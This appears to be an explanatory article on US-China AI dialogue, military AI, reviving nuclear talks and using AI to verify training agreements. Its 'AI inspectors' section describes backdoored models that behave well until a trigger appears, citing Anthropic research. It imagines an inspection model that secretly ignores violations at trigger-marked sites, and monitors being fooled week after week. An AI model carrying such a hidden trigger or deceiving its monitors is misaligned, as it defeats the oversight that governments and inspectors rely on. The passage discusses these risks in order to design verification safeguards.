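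China's commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the Dialogue's first round, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed that another would follow in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would "advance" the Dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate round they had planned.

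Bessent is also the source for the November understanding on military AI, which he described to CNBC. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to the American broadcaster VOA. His wording is very loose, since an officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in a minute would count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI precisely to decide faster than an enemy.

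Trump's statements make a stricter agreement look unlikely. On the day he received Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but one of his main requests in September was looser American controls on chips. A treaty that tracked every large cluster would be hard to reconcile with that request unless it bound American companies just as tightly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that each values AI so highly in their competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

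Smaller agreements might come first. In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with a rule they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check one another's compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while party to the 1972 convention banning such weapons, which is a good reason not to delay those checks for long.

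### Using AI to revive nuclear talks

Perry World House suggests using the current interest in AI to restart work on nuclear risks, which has stalled since New START expired. In November 2026 it announced a project to look for measures that China and the United States might both accept. It argues that governments worried about AI have already made modest progress on nuclear risk outside formal arms control. China is a leader in AI, as is the United States, so it may be more willing to talk about AI than about the size of its nuclear arsenal, which is smaller than the American one.

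Perry World House argues that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years because armed forces are slow to adopt AI. It considers this pace more important than the speed at which AI itself changes, which is the usual objection to negotiating limits. It also says the private sector's role helps, because companies publish some of their standards and testing methods, and negotiators could refer to these without exposing a secret weapons programme.

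This is persuasive for AI in warning systems and command bunkers, where new software takes years to install. It would not stop a company from breaking out to superintelligence in a data centre. Compliance with an agreement on nuclear command would also be nearly impossible to inspect, since no government will show a rival its launch software. But a state gains little by secretly automating its launch decisions, because automation can't deter rivals who don't know about it. A promise not to automate them might therefore hold with much weaker checks than a limit on AI training would need.

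### AI inspectors

AI could make an agreement on training easier to check. It could compare satellite pictures of data centres with their declared electricity use, search trade records for missing chips and learn to tell training from ordinary use by its computing patterns. It could also ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A human inspector who reads a data centre's logs learns its secrets, but an AI could read them, report only whether the site had broken the rules, and then erase what it had read.

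Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar with simpler machines. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices that measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. The owner of the plutonium had to be sure that the device was not recording more than it showed, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged the light.

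Both worries are worse with AI, because nobody can tell for certain from a model's weights what it will do. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in their input, and standard safety training failed to remove their response to the trigger. An American inspection model could pass every Chinese test and still ignore violations at American sites that displayed such a trigger.

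To reduce this risk, the two governments could each build a model, run both models on the same logs in a sealed room with no outside connection, and send people to investigate when the results differed. They could also rely as far as possible on simple instruments, such as electricity meters and counters on network cables, which engineers from both countries can take apart.

Even honest tools would make mistakes. Suppose an AI checks 2,000 data centres every week and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. That would produce about 104 false alarms a year, so the agreement would need a routine way to resolve them before anyone treated one as a breakout. If the AI had a 50% chance of catching a real violation each week, independent of other weeks, it would have a 94% chance of catching it within a month. That would be quick enough even for Aschenbrenner's three-month race if the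 other side could restart its own project within two months. But a cheat who found a way to fool the AI one week could probably do so every week, which would make the 94% estimate too high.

The side with more advanced AI would be better at both finding and hiding violations. Aschenbrenner would not make a deal until one side was far ahead, which is when his "opposing AIs" would be least reliable.
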